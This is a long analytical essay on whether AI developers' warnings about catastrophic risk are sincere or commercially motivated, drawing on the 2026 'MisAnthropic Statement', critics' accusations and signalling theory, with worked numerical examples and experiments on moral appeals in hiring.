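# How concern about AI catastrophe is used in hiring, fundraising and competition, and how outsiders can judge whether it is sincere

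## The accusation, the defence and what "sincere" means

The founders of several leading AI companies have warned that AI might cause a catastrophe, some of them before they had a company. In this debate, a catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills very large numbers of people or permanently takes control from humanity; existential risk is its extreme form. These warnings have since helped the companies hire researchers, raise money, sell products and argue for laws. People now disagree publicly about whether the founders mean what they say, and the dispute is confused because a belief can be sincere and still be useful to the person who holds it.

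*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading. It says Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build something the company itself warns about, AI that does the work of building better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. It also says the company has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that suit it.

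The statement has an unusual mix of signatories. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "e/acc" movement under the name Beff Jezos and wants AI built as fast as possible. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist who has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover, signed alongside the founders of PauseAI, who campaign on those fears. Other signatories include three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, Nobel laureates in economics and physics, open-source developers, novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the group as only one member of "a rare coalition",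 but the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the Center.

People who agree on so little could all sign the text because it takes no position on whether the danger is real. Soares can accept Anthropic's warning as true and object that the company is racing anyway, while Verdon can dismiss the warning as a sales pitch. The range of signatories is therefore good evidence that distrust of Anthropic's branding is widespread, but weaker evidence for any one account of what is wrong with it. A few signatories also have business interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company.

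Anthropic generally answers such criticism by describing its strategy as a "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wants to show that careful development can succeed commercially, and to get AI companies competing on safety. A company cannot start that competition without advertising its own safety, so Anthropic does not need to deny that the branding brings in business, but it does deny that business is the purpose.

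### The companies

Google DeepMind is the oldest of these developers. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Hassabis has called for an international body on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly as a counterweight to Google. Earlier that year Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His later remarks are more optimistic, and in 2023 he said he did not expect everyone to go extinct.

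Anthropic began in 2021, when seven OpenAI employees led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left the company. Former employees told Nolan that the group thought OpenAI's leaders were too careless about safety and too untrustworthy to control such a technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and many came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out where effort does the most good. The movement had come to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers.

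Musk, who had been warning about AI for about a decade, signed a public call to pause work on larger models in March 2023 and launched his own AI developer, xAI, the same year. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. Its stated plan was to build a safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) and sell nothing before then.

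Meta is the exception. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". In 2024 he said that nothing the field would build in the following year came close to posing existential risks.

Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety collected the signatures.

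### Four accusations

Critics who call the warnings insincere often make several charges at once. The blogger Scott Alexander separates three: that companies talk up danger to hype their products, to distract from the harm AI does now, or to win rules that shut out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects all three, arguing that experts with no tie to the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be remarkably stupid. The first two points are good evidence about belief, but they do less to answer the charge that someone who always believed the warning later found a use for it.

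In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, states the hype charge concisely. He argues that investors have put enormous sums into AI that only an enormously powerful product could justify, and that a technology capable of wiping out civilisation can surely handle routine work such as email. He does not think this makes the warnings false, or even deliberate marketing, because they can express alarm and advertise the product at the same time.

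If companies warn of AI catastrophe to increase sales, their warnings should become more prominent around product launches and funding rounds, and should emphasise what the models can do rather than defects a customer might sue over. Other companies selling AI should issue similar warnings. That last prediction holds up poorly, because the heads of Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have had at least as much to sell and have mostly dismissed the danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that talk of existential risk had caused the boom in AI investment, and found none. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the paper attributes both the funding and the worry to ChatGPT's success. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.) This finding concerns only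 the market as a whole, and a reputation for safety could still win one company business at another's expense.

The charge that talk of AI catastrophe is a distraction comes mostly from people who study discrimination, fraud and misinformation. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European watchdog, compares the AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research. He argues that while tobacco firms cast doubt on a present harm, AI firms draw attention to a future one, so that present harms look small and the companies look like the only people who can manage the danger. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) bases this argument on timing. Executives called for a moratorium in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and none of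 them stopped work. In September the president of the European Commission repeated the language of extinction in a speech, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

If executives warn of catastrophe to distract from present harms, their warnings should surge when lawmakers get close to regulating those harms, and attention to the harms should then fall. The events of 2023 fit this pattern, but the release of ChatGPT four months before the moratorium letter would explain the surge just as well. In the critics' argument, as Swoboda and colleagues set it out, talk of catastrophe increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, and turns public discussion, and then legislation, towards the future and away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find the same gap here, since critics mostly show that these things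 happened together without showing that the talk caused them. More investment, for example, could pay for work on both kinds of harm. Kayser-Bril himself thinks plain opportunism is more likely than a secret agreement among executives.

A narrower version of the complaint is easier to check, because it concerns what a company tests for. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's policies have from the start focused too much on distant catastrophe and too little on ordinary chatbot errors and other harm from current AI. Cybersecurity researchers have reported that criminals used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. Khlaaf's argument is about priorities, and it could be right even if the company believed all its own warnings.

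The third charge is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they govern. If AI is too dangerous for just anyone to build, governments may end up trusting only a few large, well-connected companies with it. Alexander calls this the most popular of the stories. If it is true, a company will support licences and paperwork that cost a large firm little more than a small one, because these burden small rivals most, and will oppose any duty that falls only on the largest developers. A company that is truly worried should accept rules that hurt it more than its competitors.

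Critics are not always consistent about what behaviour their accusation predicts. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. A company would do that to escape regulation, whereas one trying to capture its regulators would want strict bills that suited it. An accusation that fits both support for a bill and opposition to it cannot be tested until somebody says which clauses the company wanted. Anthropic also warned prospective shareholders that its safety stance might bring political backlash and disproportionate action from regulators, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Such filings list even unlikely risks, so this is weak evidence. Still, if the stance had turned regulators against the company, it would be working poorly as a way to capture them.

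The last accusation, made mainly by people who share the fear, is that worry gives founders and staff a moral licence, a feeling that their good intentions entitle them to do what they would condemn in others. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, spoke of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". On this account, the warnings are sincere in private as well as in public. If the accusation is right, we would expect the company to weaken safeguards whenever they threaten its place in the race, and to cite its mission as the reason each time.

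Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Coxon also insisted that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this is not a marketing stunt. Proof that Amodei sincerely believes this would support the case of a critic like Coxon but seriously weaken that of a critic like Kayser-Bril. Both can call a company hypocritical, but their accusations depend on opposite answers to whether its concern is sincere.

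### Belief, motive and conduct

"Sincere" can mean at least three things: that a person believes the risk is real, that they care about it enough for it to be among the reasons for what they do, or that it has led them to change decisions when it would have been cheaper or more profitable not to. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others. In the full sense, sincere concern means believing the risk is real and caring enough that it would change some decisions, even to one's own disadvantage. Instrumental use means invoking the risk because doing so brings staff, money, customers or favourable rules, whether or not the speaker believes in it.

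Someone can believe AI might wipe out humanity without being concerned about it. By several accounts, Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, has granted this possibility in private and dismissed efforts to prevent it as "speciesist". A company's conduct can also differ from its managers' beliefs. It may test its models thoroughly because large customers insist on it, even though its managers think the whole subject is science fiction.

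Franzen also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. It is hard to doubt that Hubinger believes this, but outsiders can't judge from his estimate whether Anthropic behaves as an organisation should if the figure is right.

Motive is the hardest of the three to judge, and people may judge their own no better than outsiders do. A founder who gets rich if the company grows has a constant incentive to find arguments for growth persuasive. The founder can be biased this way without lying, by checking welcome arguments less carefully than unwelcome ones. Often there are two motives, either of which would have been enough to lead to the same decision. Usually nobody can test whether the founder would have done the same without the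 reward.

Amodei ran into this difficulty in October 2026, in a public exchange with the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin had listed nine complaints about Anthropic, including its $500 billion in deals for computing power. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that he said had cost the company money, such as heavy filtering of biological questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), agrees that the costs were substantial. He also notes that Amodei admitted one could suggest an ulterior motive for every item, and he thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions.

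### "Better us than them"

The argument that makes belief hardest to separate from self-interest is that a person who fears AI should build it, because otherwise someone worse will. Anthropic has argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to others, and has called this position "a calculated bet". A forum user, kouteiheika, quoted this passage from Anthropic in order to scoff at it. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which Amodei makes the argument in more political terms. He writes that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast is reckless, and that Anthropic has sought a middle way.

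The argument needs four premises: that powerful AI will arrive whether or not this company builds it, that whoever is at the front has real influence over how AI develops, that this company is more careful than the one that would otherwise be there, and that its joining does not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, and a made-up example shows how easily that premise can fail. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if careless companies lead the field. A careful new company would spread better habits and lower the risk by *s* percentage points. But it would also add a competitor, and the extra haste would raise the risk by *h* points. The researcher should found the company only if *s* is greater than *h*. With *s* at five, founding it lowers the risk to 18% if *h* is three but raises it to 22% if *h* is seven.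 Nobody can measure either number, and the person guessing them will own the company. Each of Anthropic's seven founders now holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR. Someone who cared only about the money would found the company whatever *s* and *h* were, so an outsider can learn very little about a founder's sincerity from the founding alone.

The argument is also available to anyone. OpenAI's founders did not want to leave the field to Google, Anthropic's did not trust OpenAI, and Sutskever left OpenAI to build the safe version. Each decision may have been reasonable for the people who made it, but each added a competitor. Altman has called the rivalry a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it is bad. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. These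 researchers are disputing the third or fourth premise, which they can do without doubting Amodei's good faith.

The argument may still be sound, because staying out does not remove the danger if rivals really will press on regardless. But someone who holds it sincerely, unlike a mere profiteer, should be glad to see a more careful rival take the lead. They should also want an agreement that slows everyone down, and Amodei's essay does call for one. Finally, they should be able to name a point at which they would stop, though the argument tends to justify going past any such point. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, it reasoned that a pause by one developer while others moved ahead could leave the world less safe. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, takes this to mean that the company will keep up with rivals even where a release is unsafe, and commits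 itself to caution only while it is in the lead. Calvin's complaints included a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that better.

### Reassurance pays too

People who are optimistic about AI can have self-interested motives, just as people who warn about it can. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large AI models, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology and compared it to a microwave oven. He may well believe this, but he would also lose a great deal if governments disagreed and capped the size of training runs.

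Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called The Midas Project, tried to trace where reassurance comes from. After Coxon's resignation, Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, gathered more than 10,000 posts from dozens of Twitter accounts that were attacking people who warn about AI, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Each line spiked straight after the resignation. Many of the posts came from accounts with ties to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and to political groups that AI companies and investors support. These accounts usually claimed that safety advocates are a front for their funders, and Johnston replies that the description fits the accusers equally well. He cannot distinguish a coordinated campaign from like-minded people reacting to the same news with this method, and he picked the accounts because they were pushing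 this message. Several of the busiest accounts had no known link to the industry. Johnston is not neutral either, since he signed the MisAnthropic Statement.

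## What signalling theory says an outsider can infer

Warnings and reassurances about AI can both make money for the people who give them, so an outsider cannot tell who is sincere by asking who profits. For about fifty years, economists have studied situations in which one party knows something that others cannot see and has a reason to misreport it. Signalling theory addresses how much the others can learn from what that party says and does. Here the hidden fact is a developer's motive, and a signal is any statement or act from which outsiders infer it.

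### Warnings as cheap talk

Most of what executives say about AI risk is close to cheap talk, a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, even if it proves false. A chief executive who says that AI might kill everyone pays no fine if it doesn't.

Listeners can still learn from cheap talk if they and the speaker want similar things. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a speaker who knows more than the listener, and a listener whose decision affects them both. They proved that the speaker will in effect reveal only a range within which the truth lies. The more similar their preferences, the more the listener can learn.

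Wolitzky (2024) solves a simple version of this model in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, and it can be restated in terms of AI. Suppose the danger from a new system is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A government wants the strictness of its rules to match the danger. The company, which knows the danger, wants rules 0.1 stricter than that, perhaps because they would hold back smaller rivals. If the government believed whatever figure the company reported, the company would always add 0.1. The government would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would add more, and soon the government could learn nothing from the exact figures.

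The company could still credibly say whether the danger is "low" (under 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). The government would then set its rules at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A company that sees a danger of exactly 0.3 would like rules at 0.4, which is equally far from both settings. Companies that see less danger prefer the lower setting and companies that see more prefer the higher one, so none of them has a reason to lie. If the company's bias were only 0.02, it could credibly distinguish five levels of danger. With a bias of 0.25 or more, it could not credibly distinguish any levels, and the government would do best to ignore it.

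The arithmetic is the same for a chip seller who wants the rules too lax, or for a campaign group whose donations rise with public alarm. But it applies only if the listener knows how biased the speaker is, and people who argue about AI companies disagree about that. Distrust can also sustain itself. As Wolitzky notes, every game of this kind has an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own actions) where the listener ignores all messages, so the speaker has no reason to make them informative.

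The example concerns how dangerous the technology is. Cheap talk is much less informative about the speaker's own good faith, because sincere and insincere companies both want to be thought sincere. Wolitzky gives this as a standard case in which talk conveys nothing, because the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. So a warning may contain some information about the danger but none about the speaker's motive, however heartfelt it is.

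Comparisons are a partial exception. Wolitzky describes a seller who wants the buyer to take one of two goods but doesn't care which. The seller's praise for both is worthless, but the buyer can believe the seller about which is better, and in the example this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same logic, a company that profits equally from fear of any AI danger could be a good source on whether cyberattacks or engineered pathogens are the greater worry. But it would be a poor source on whether catastrophe matters more than ordinary chatbot errors if it prefers one of those answers, as critics like Khlaaf suspect. Even a slight preference might make such comparisons unreliable, and Wolitzky treats the robustness of the result as an open problem.

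### When an act separates the sincere from the insincere

If talk is such weak evidence, outsiders have to look at what companies do. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when an act can reveal something that words cannot, using the example of employers and education. A less productive worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more productive worker is worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Workers can buy education, which in this example adds nothing to their output. Each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker one half, perhaps because the more productive worker finds studying easier.

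Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 1/2. A less productive worker nets 2 − *y\** with the education and 1 without it, so skips it if *y\** is greater than 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − *y\**/2 with it, which is more than 1 if *y\** is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though nobody learned anything useful. This works only because education costs the more productive workers less. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it.

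A sincere AI developer pays as much for the engineers and computing time that safety measures require as a cynical rival does. But it also values the safety itself, so its net cost is lower. The net cost, which is the expense minus whatever the measure is worth to the firm in itself, is the cost that matters. Spence allows for this too, treating education that people enjoy for its own sake as less costly.

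Call the cost of a safety measure *C*, the value that a sincere firm puts on the safety itself *V*, and the gain from being believed *B*. The sincere firm acts if *V* + *B* is greater than *C*, or in other words if *B* is greater than *C* − *V*. The insincere firm puts no value on the safety, so it acts only if *B* is greater than *C*. The measure separates them when

*C* − *V* < *B* < *C*

That is, the gain from being believed has to exceed the sincere firm's net cost and fall short of the insincere firm's.

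Suppose the measure costs 10 and the sincere firm values the safety at 6. Its net cost is then 4, while the insincere firm's is 10. The table shows what each firm would gain or lose by adopting the measure, under three assumptions about how much being believed is worth.

| Gain from being believed | Sincere firm | Insincere firm | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −7 | Neither |
| 7 | +3 | −3 | Only the sincere firm |
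| 12 | +8 | +2 | Both |

At 7, an outsider who sees a firm take the measure can be sure it is sincere. At 12 the two firms pool, meaning that they act alike, and the outsider can't tell which is sincere. They also pool at 3, where neither takes the measure, so the outsider would be wrong to treat the sincere firm's inaction as proof of indifference.

When the value of a reputation for safety rises from 7 to 12, the sincere firm cares just as much and behaves the same way. But insincere firms now gain by imitating it, so its conduct no longer sets it apart. A reputation for safety therefore becomes weaker evidence of sincerity as it becomes more profitable. Spence makes a similar point about education, which may stop working as a signal if it is so productive that everyone invests heavily in it.

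Giving money away would be a weaker signal of sincerity than the safety measure. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* contrasts signals like Spence's with "burned money", which costs every sender the same. Burned money can still inform in some situations, but a firm that burned 10 here would get no safety in return. Sincere and insincere firms would therefore face the same choice, unless the sincere firm gained more from being believed.

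The condition also creates a problem for Anthropic's "race to the top", a strategy that succeeds when rivals copy a safety measure because customers and recruits have come to expect it. That may well be good for the world, but once everyone has copied the measure, outsiders can no longer use it to tell whether Anthropic, or anyone else, took it out of concern. Spence found that a whole job market can end up in this state, where employers learn nothing from a qualification but everyone gets it because they would look less productive without it. The same could happen with safety frameworks, the policies in which developers say which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Outsiders would then give a company no credit for having one, but would still think badly of a company that didn't.

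The table makes the change look more sudden than it would be, because it assumes that outsiders keep rewarding a gesture in full after every firm has started making it. Suppose instead that half of all firms are sincere and that the reward is proportional to outsiders' confidence, so that a firm gets 12 if they are certain it is sincere and 6 if they think the odds are even. If every insincere firm took the measure, the reward would fall to 6, which is less than the cost of 10. If none did, the reward would be 12, and copying would be profitable. The reward settles at 10, equal to the cost, when one insincere firm in five copies the measure. Outsiders should then be about 83% confident that a firm taking the measure is sincere.

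In this version, confidence settles at *C* divided by *B*. It falls to about 63% when certainty is worth 16, and to its starting level of 50% when certainty is worth 20.

### How far one act should move an observer

In practice, some sincere firms will skip a measure because they are short of money or think it useless, and some insincere firms will take it because a large customer asked. An observer therefore needs to know what share of sincere firms would take the measure and what share of insincere firms would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these shares with how likely the observer already thought it was that the firm was sincere.

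If half of 200 firms are sincere, an observer who knows nothing else about a firm would put the probability that it is sincere at 50%. If 90% of the sincere firms and 60% of the insincere ones would take a certain measure, 150 firms take it, 90 of them sincere, so seeing a firm take it raises the probability only to 60%. If only 20% of the insincere firms would take it, 110 firms do, 90 of them sincere, and the probability rises to about 82%. The sincere firms behave the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how many insincere firms would take the measure, which people tend to forget when an act impresses them.

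An observer can learn more when a company skips a precaution than when it takes one. With the 90% and 60% figures, 50 firms do not take the measure, and only 10 of them are sincere. So a routine precaution raises the observer's estimate of the chance that a company is sincere by ten percentage points if the company takes it, and lowers it by thirty if the company doesn't.

People with different initial beliefs can also see the same act, reason correctly about it and still disagree. After the stronger of the two acts, a critic who initially saw a 10% chance that the concern was sincere should move to 33%, and an admirer who began at 90% should move to nearly 98%.

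Several acts together can be strong evidence of sincerity, but only if an insincere firm's reasons for each would be unrelated. Two such acts, each as telling as the stronger one, would raise the observer's confidence that the firm is sincere from 50% to about 95%. If an insincere firm would do both to protect its brand, the second adds almost nothing. The list of costly decisions that Amodei gave Calvin is therefore weaker evidence than its length suggests if one commercial strategy would explain most of them.

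Nobody has measured these rates for AI companies, and perhaps nobody can. Spence's employers eventually learn how productive their recruits are and correct their beliefs before the next round of hiring, but outsiders get no such correction about a founder's motives, so the figures they put into the formula are guesses. The formula is still useful for showing which guess causes a disagreement, and usually it is the one about insincere firms.

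### Four kinds of cost

The costs of a signal differ in when the signaller bears them and in whether keeping its word reduces them. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, uses these differences to sort AI policies into four kinds of costly signal. (Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time.) The four kinds come from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which is about how states make threats of war believable.

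A sender ties its hands when it makes a promise that it would suffer for breaking but would lose nothing by keeping. CSET's examples include a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models. Such a promise is credible only to the extent that others can notice and punish a breach.

Sunk costs are incurred at the start and can't be recovered, whatever the sender does next. A large investment in testing facilities is one example. Installment costs are also unavoidable but come later, such as the expense of verifying AI systems every year. *Decoding Intentions* counts Anthropic's delayed release of Claude as an installment cost.

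A sender pays a reducible cost at the start and recovers some of it later, depending on what it does. CSET's example is investing in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow. A developer that intends to check its models before release will get more use out of that research than one that doesn't. The signal is weaker if the research also makes the product easier to sell, because an insincere developer would then recover its money too.

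Quek tested how each kind of cost affects belief, in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each of them read that Country X had threatened to go to war over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6. The average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
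|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small reducible costs made a threat more credible, but small costs of the other three kinds did not. Even a high installment cost was not clearly better than none. If people judge companies in the same way, minor safety gestures may win very little trust. That is a large assumption, since the participants were judging threats between two imaginary countries. The ratings also measure what people found believable, not whether they were right to believe it.

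Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the four costs to the harder problem of how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. Sunk and installment costs are weak signals here, because an aggressive state has more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one does. It can incur whatever costs the restrained state incurs, wait until it has the advantage and then attack.

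The same thing can happen with companies. Suppose being believed is worth 7 to the sincere firm in the earlier example, but 11 to the insincere one, because it plans to exploit the trust later. Both will now pay 10 for the safety measure, so outsiders learn nothing from the payment. A large sacrifice is therefore weak evidence if the company could expect a larger reward for deceiving people.

Patell and Guest raise two further difficulties that grow with time. A penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial for a state that AI has made far richer and more powerful. Motives can also change, as new people take charge or the old ones change their minds. The same can happen at a company that takes on new investors or loses the staff who cared most, so an act that was good evidence of its motives one year may be a poor guide five years later.

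Reducible costs are among the more promising options that Patell and Guest discuss. They suggest that the United States could place assets in escrow, which it would get back if it kept its commitment and lose if it broke it. An AI developer could do the same with money or shares. The deposit would have to be worth more than the developer could gain by breaking its commitment, and in a race to build the most valuable technology in the world, that could be more than any company would agree to.

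A promise can also make a company's later conduct easier to interpret, if the company cannot get out of it. *Signaling with Commitment* (Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, 2025) gives the example of an organisation that handles complaints and would rather dismiss them all. Outsiders who see a dismissal learn nothing about whether the complaint was valid. If the organisation can bind itself to a procedure in advance, it will in some circumstances choose one that upholds a share of the valid complaints, because a dismissal then becomes better evidence that a complaint was unfounded, and outsiders stop retaliating. A safety framework could do something similar for the decision to release a model, since the company writes it before knowing the test results, but only if the company cannot rewrite it once the results are in.

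### Faking a signal, and playing to several audiences

A signal can also work because it is hard to fake, regardless of how much the sender gives up to send it. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) examines how AI developers signal that their work is good for society, and how difficult each signal would be to send falsely. In one of her examples from biology, a Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator jumps high into the air, which a slow or sick gazelle cannot do. In another, poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have bright colours too, and the more common these harmless frogs are, the less reason a predator has to heed the warning. A published list of ethical principles is much more like the colours than the jump. An outside audit is harder to fake, provided the company does not choose what the auditors see.

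Rosenstock acknowledges that nobody can observe intentions directly, so there is no sure way to distinguish an honest commitment from an identical one that a company makes to please its customers and regulators. She adds that a company's principles can be useless for predicting what it will do even if the people who wrote them were sincere.

Deceptions that last are usually small. A grocer who sells 2 kg of rice as 5 kg will soon lose customers, but one who shaves a little off a vague measure like a "bushel" may get away with it for years. The words "safe" and "responsible" are at least as vague. Rosenstock notes that companies also mislead without saying anything untrue, for instance by publicising the tests a product did well on and leaving out related ones it did badly on. Critics call it safetywashing, by analogy with greenwashing, when an organisation presents itself or its product as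 safer than its conduct warrants.

Even an accurate measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Rosenstock illustrates it with a story from colonial India, where officials who wanted fewer cobras paid a bounty for dead ones and people began to breed them. If investors and regulators reward a high score on some safety test, developers will find ways to raise the score, including some that have little to do with safety.

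A public signal also reaches several audiences. When a company announces that it has held back a dangerous model, recruits, customers, investors, lawmakers and rivals all hear it, and may draw different conclusions. In the separating condition, the gain from being believed is the total across all of them, so an observer who overlooks one audience can mistake a profitable act for a sacrifice. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and brings in recruits worth 3 and customers worth 4. An observer who counts only those gains would conclude that only a sincere firm would adopt it. If the measure also wins favours from lawmakers worth 5, the total gain is 12, and an insincere firm would adopt it too.

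Having several audiences can also keep a speaker honest. Wolitzky explains that if a speaker wants one listener to believe more than the truth and another to believe less, it may have to tell the truth in public, because exaggerating in either direction would hurt it with one of them. An AI company might be in this position if it wanted to alarm lawmakers about its models and reassure business customers. But having to speak publicly can also prevent communication that would have worked in private. A company might be frank with a regulator whose aims it shares, yet say nothing useful in public because a second audience would use the information against it.

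When every audience rewards the same exaggeration, none of them gives the speaker a reason to avoid it. Serazio describes this situation, in which the claim that alarms the public also persuades investors that the product is powerful.

### What a price cannot show

When a firm pays 10 for a safety measure, outsiders learn that it expected at least 10 in return, but not why it valued the measure. In the example, *V* stood for the value of safety to a firm that fears catastrophe, but the arithmetic would be the same if it stood for a fear of lawsuits or the founder's pride. A firm might also pay to support a strict law because the law would hurt its rivals more, which is how the alliances that economists call "bootleggers and Baptists" form. So even a perfect separation only distinguishes firms that had some further reason to act from firms that had none.

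The company must also have chosen to make the sacrifice. If it had no real alternative, as Mowshowitz thinks was the case for several items on Amodei's list, outsiders can learn very little from it about what the company wanted.

Rich firms can also pay more easily. A delay that costs $100 million would take a year's revenue from a company with annual sales of $100 million, but only 1% from a company with sales of $10 billion. If both accept the delay, the smaller company has given much stronger evidence of how much it cares. As the leading developers grow, any given sum therefore becomes weaker evidence of their sincerity. Outsiders should also be careful about holding inaction against a small company, which may be sincere but unable to afford the expense.

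If a firm expected an action to stay secret, it did not take that action to improve its reputation. *B* is then zero, and the firm acts only if it values the result more than the cost. The sincere firm in the example values the safety at 6, so it would secretly pay 5 for it but not 10. The insincere firm would pay nothing. Old records have a similar advantage. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can alter, from indices, which they cannot, and he counts a person's past record among the indices. A founder who can give a new speech whenever it is useful still cannot change what he wrote to a friend before there was a company to promote.

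## Experiments and polls on whether moral appeals work

Whether a company's sacrifice can show that it is sincere depends on how much the company gains from being believed. People who accuse AI companies of exploiting fear usually assume that the gain is large. Economists have tested part of this assumption by setting up small businesses, or posing as them, and telling only some applicants that the employer cared about society. None of these employers was an AI developer, but the results give some idea of how much employers gain from moral appeals and how such appeals can backfire.

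### Workers who accept less

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two experiments in online labour markets, where people take short jobs from employers they never meet. The workers did not know they were in a study.

In the first, Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk and offered American workers a one-minute job interpreting an image. While they waited to hear if they were eligible, most of them read about the company's gifts to charity and the rest did not. They then marked which payments, from 0 to 30 cents, they would accept. Burbano drew a payment at random and gave the job only to people who had said they would take that amount, so nobody could gain by overstating their price. The 342 workers who read about the gifts wanted 14.0 cents on average, about 11% less than the 15.8 cents wanted by the 92 who did not, but the evidence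 for this difference is weak by the usual statistical standards.

Workers with perfect ratings from past employers responded much more to the message. Without it, they wanted about 7 cents more than everyone else, and the message cut that difference by about 6 cents.

In the second experiment, a real start-up advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a freelance marketplace, and told a random half of the applicants that it wanted to have "a positive impact on the broader community and on the environment". Those applicants bid $73 on average, while the others bid $131, so the message seems to have cut the price of the work by 44%, the figure people usually quote.

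There were only 79 applicants, though, and a few very high bids raised the average bid among those who had not read the message. When Burbano left out the most extreme bids and adjusted for the applicants' characteristics, the gap shrank from $57 to $33 or $28, depending on which bids counted as extreme. The message also mentioned excellent service to consumers, and it asked applicants to "support us" in being responsible, which some may have taken as a hint to bid low. The effect is probably real, but 44% is likely too high.

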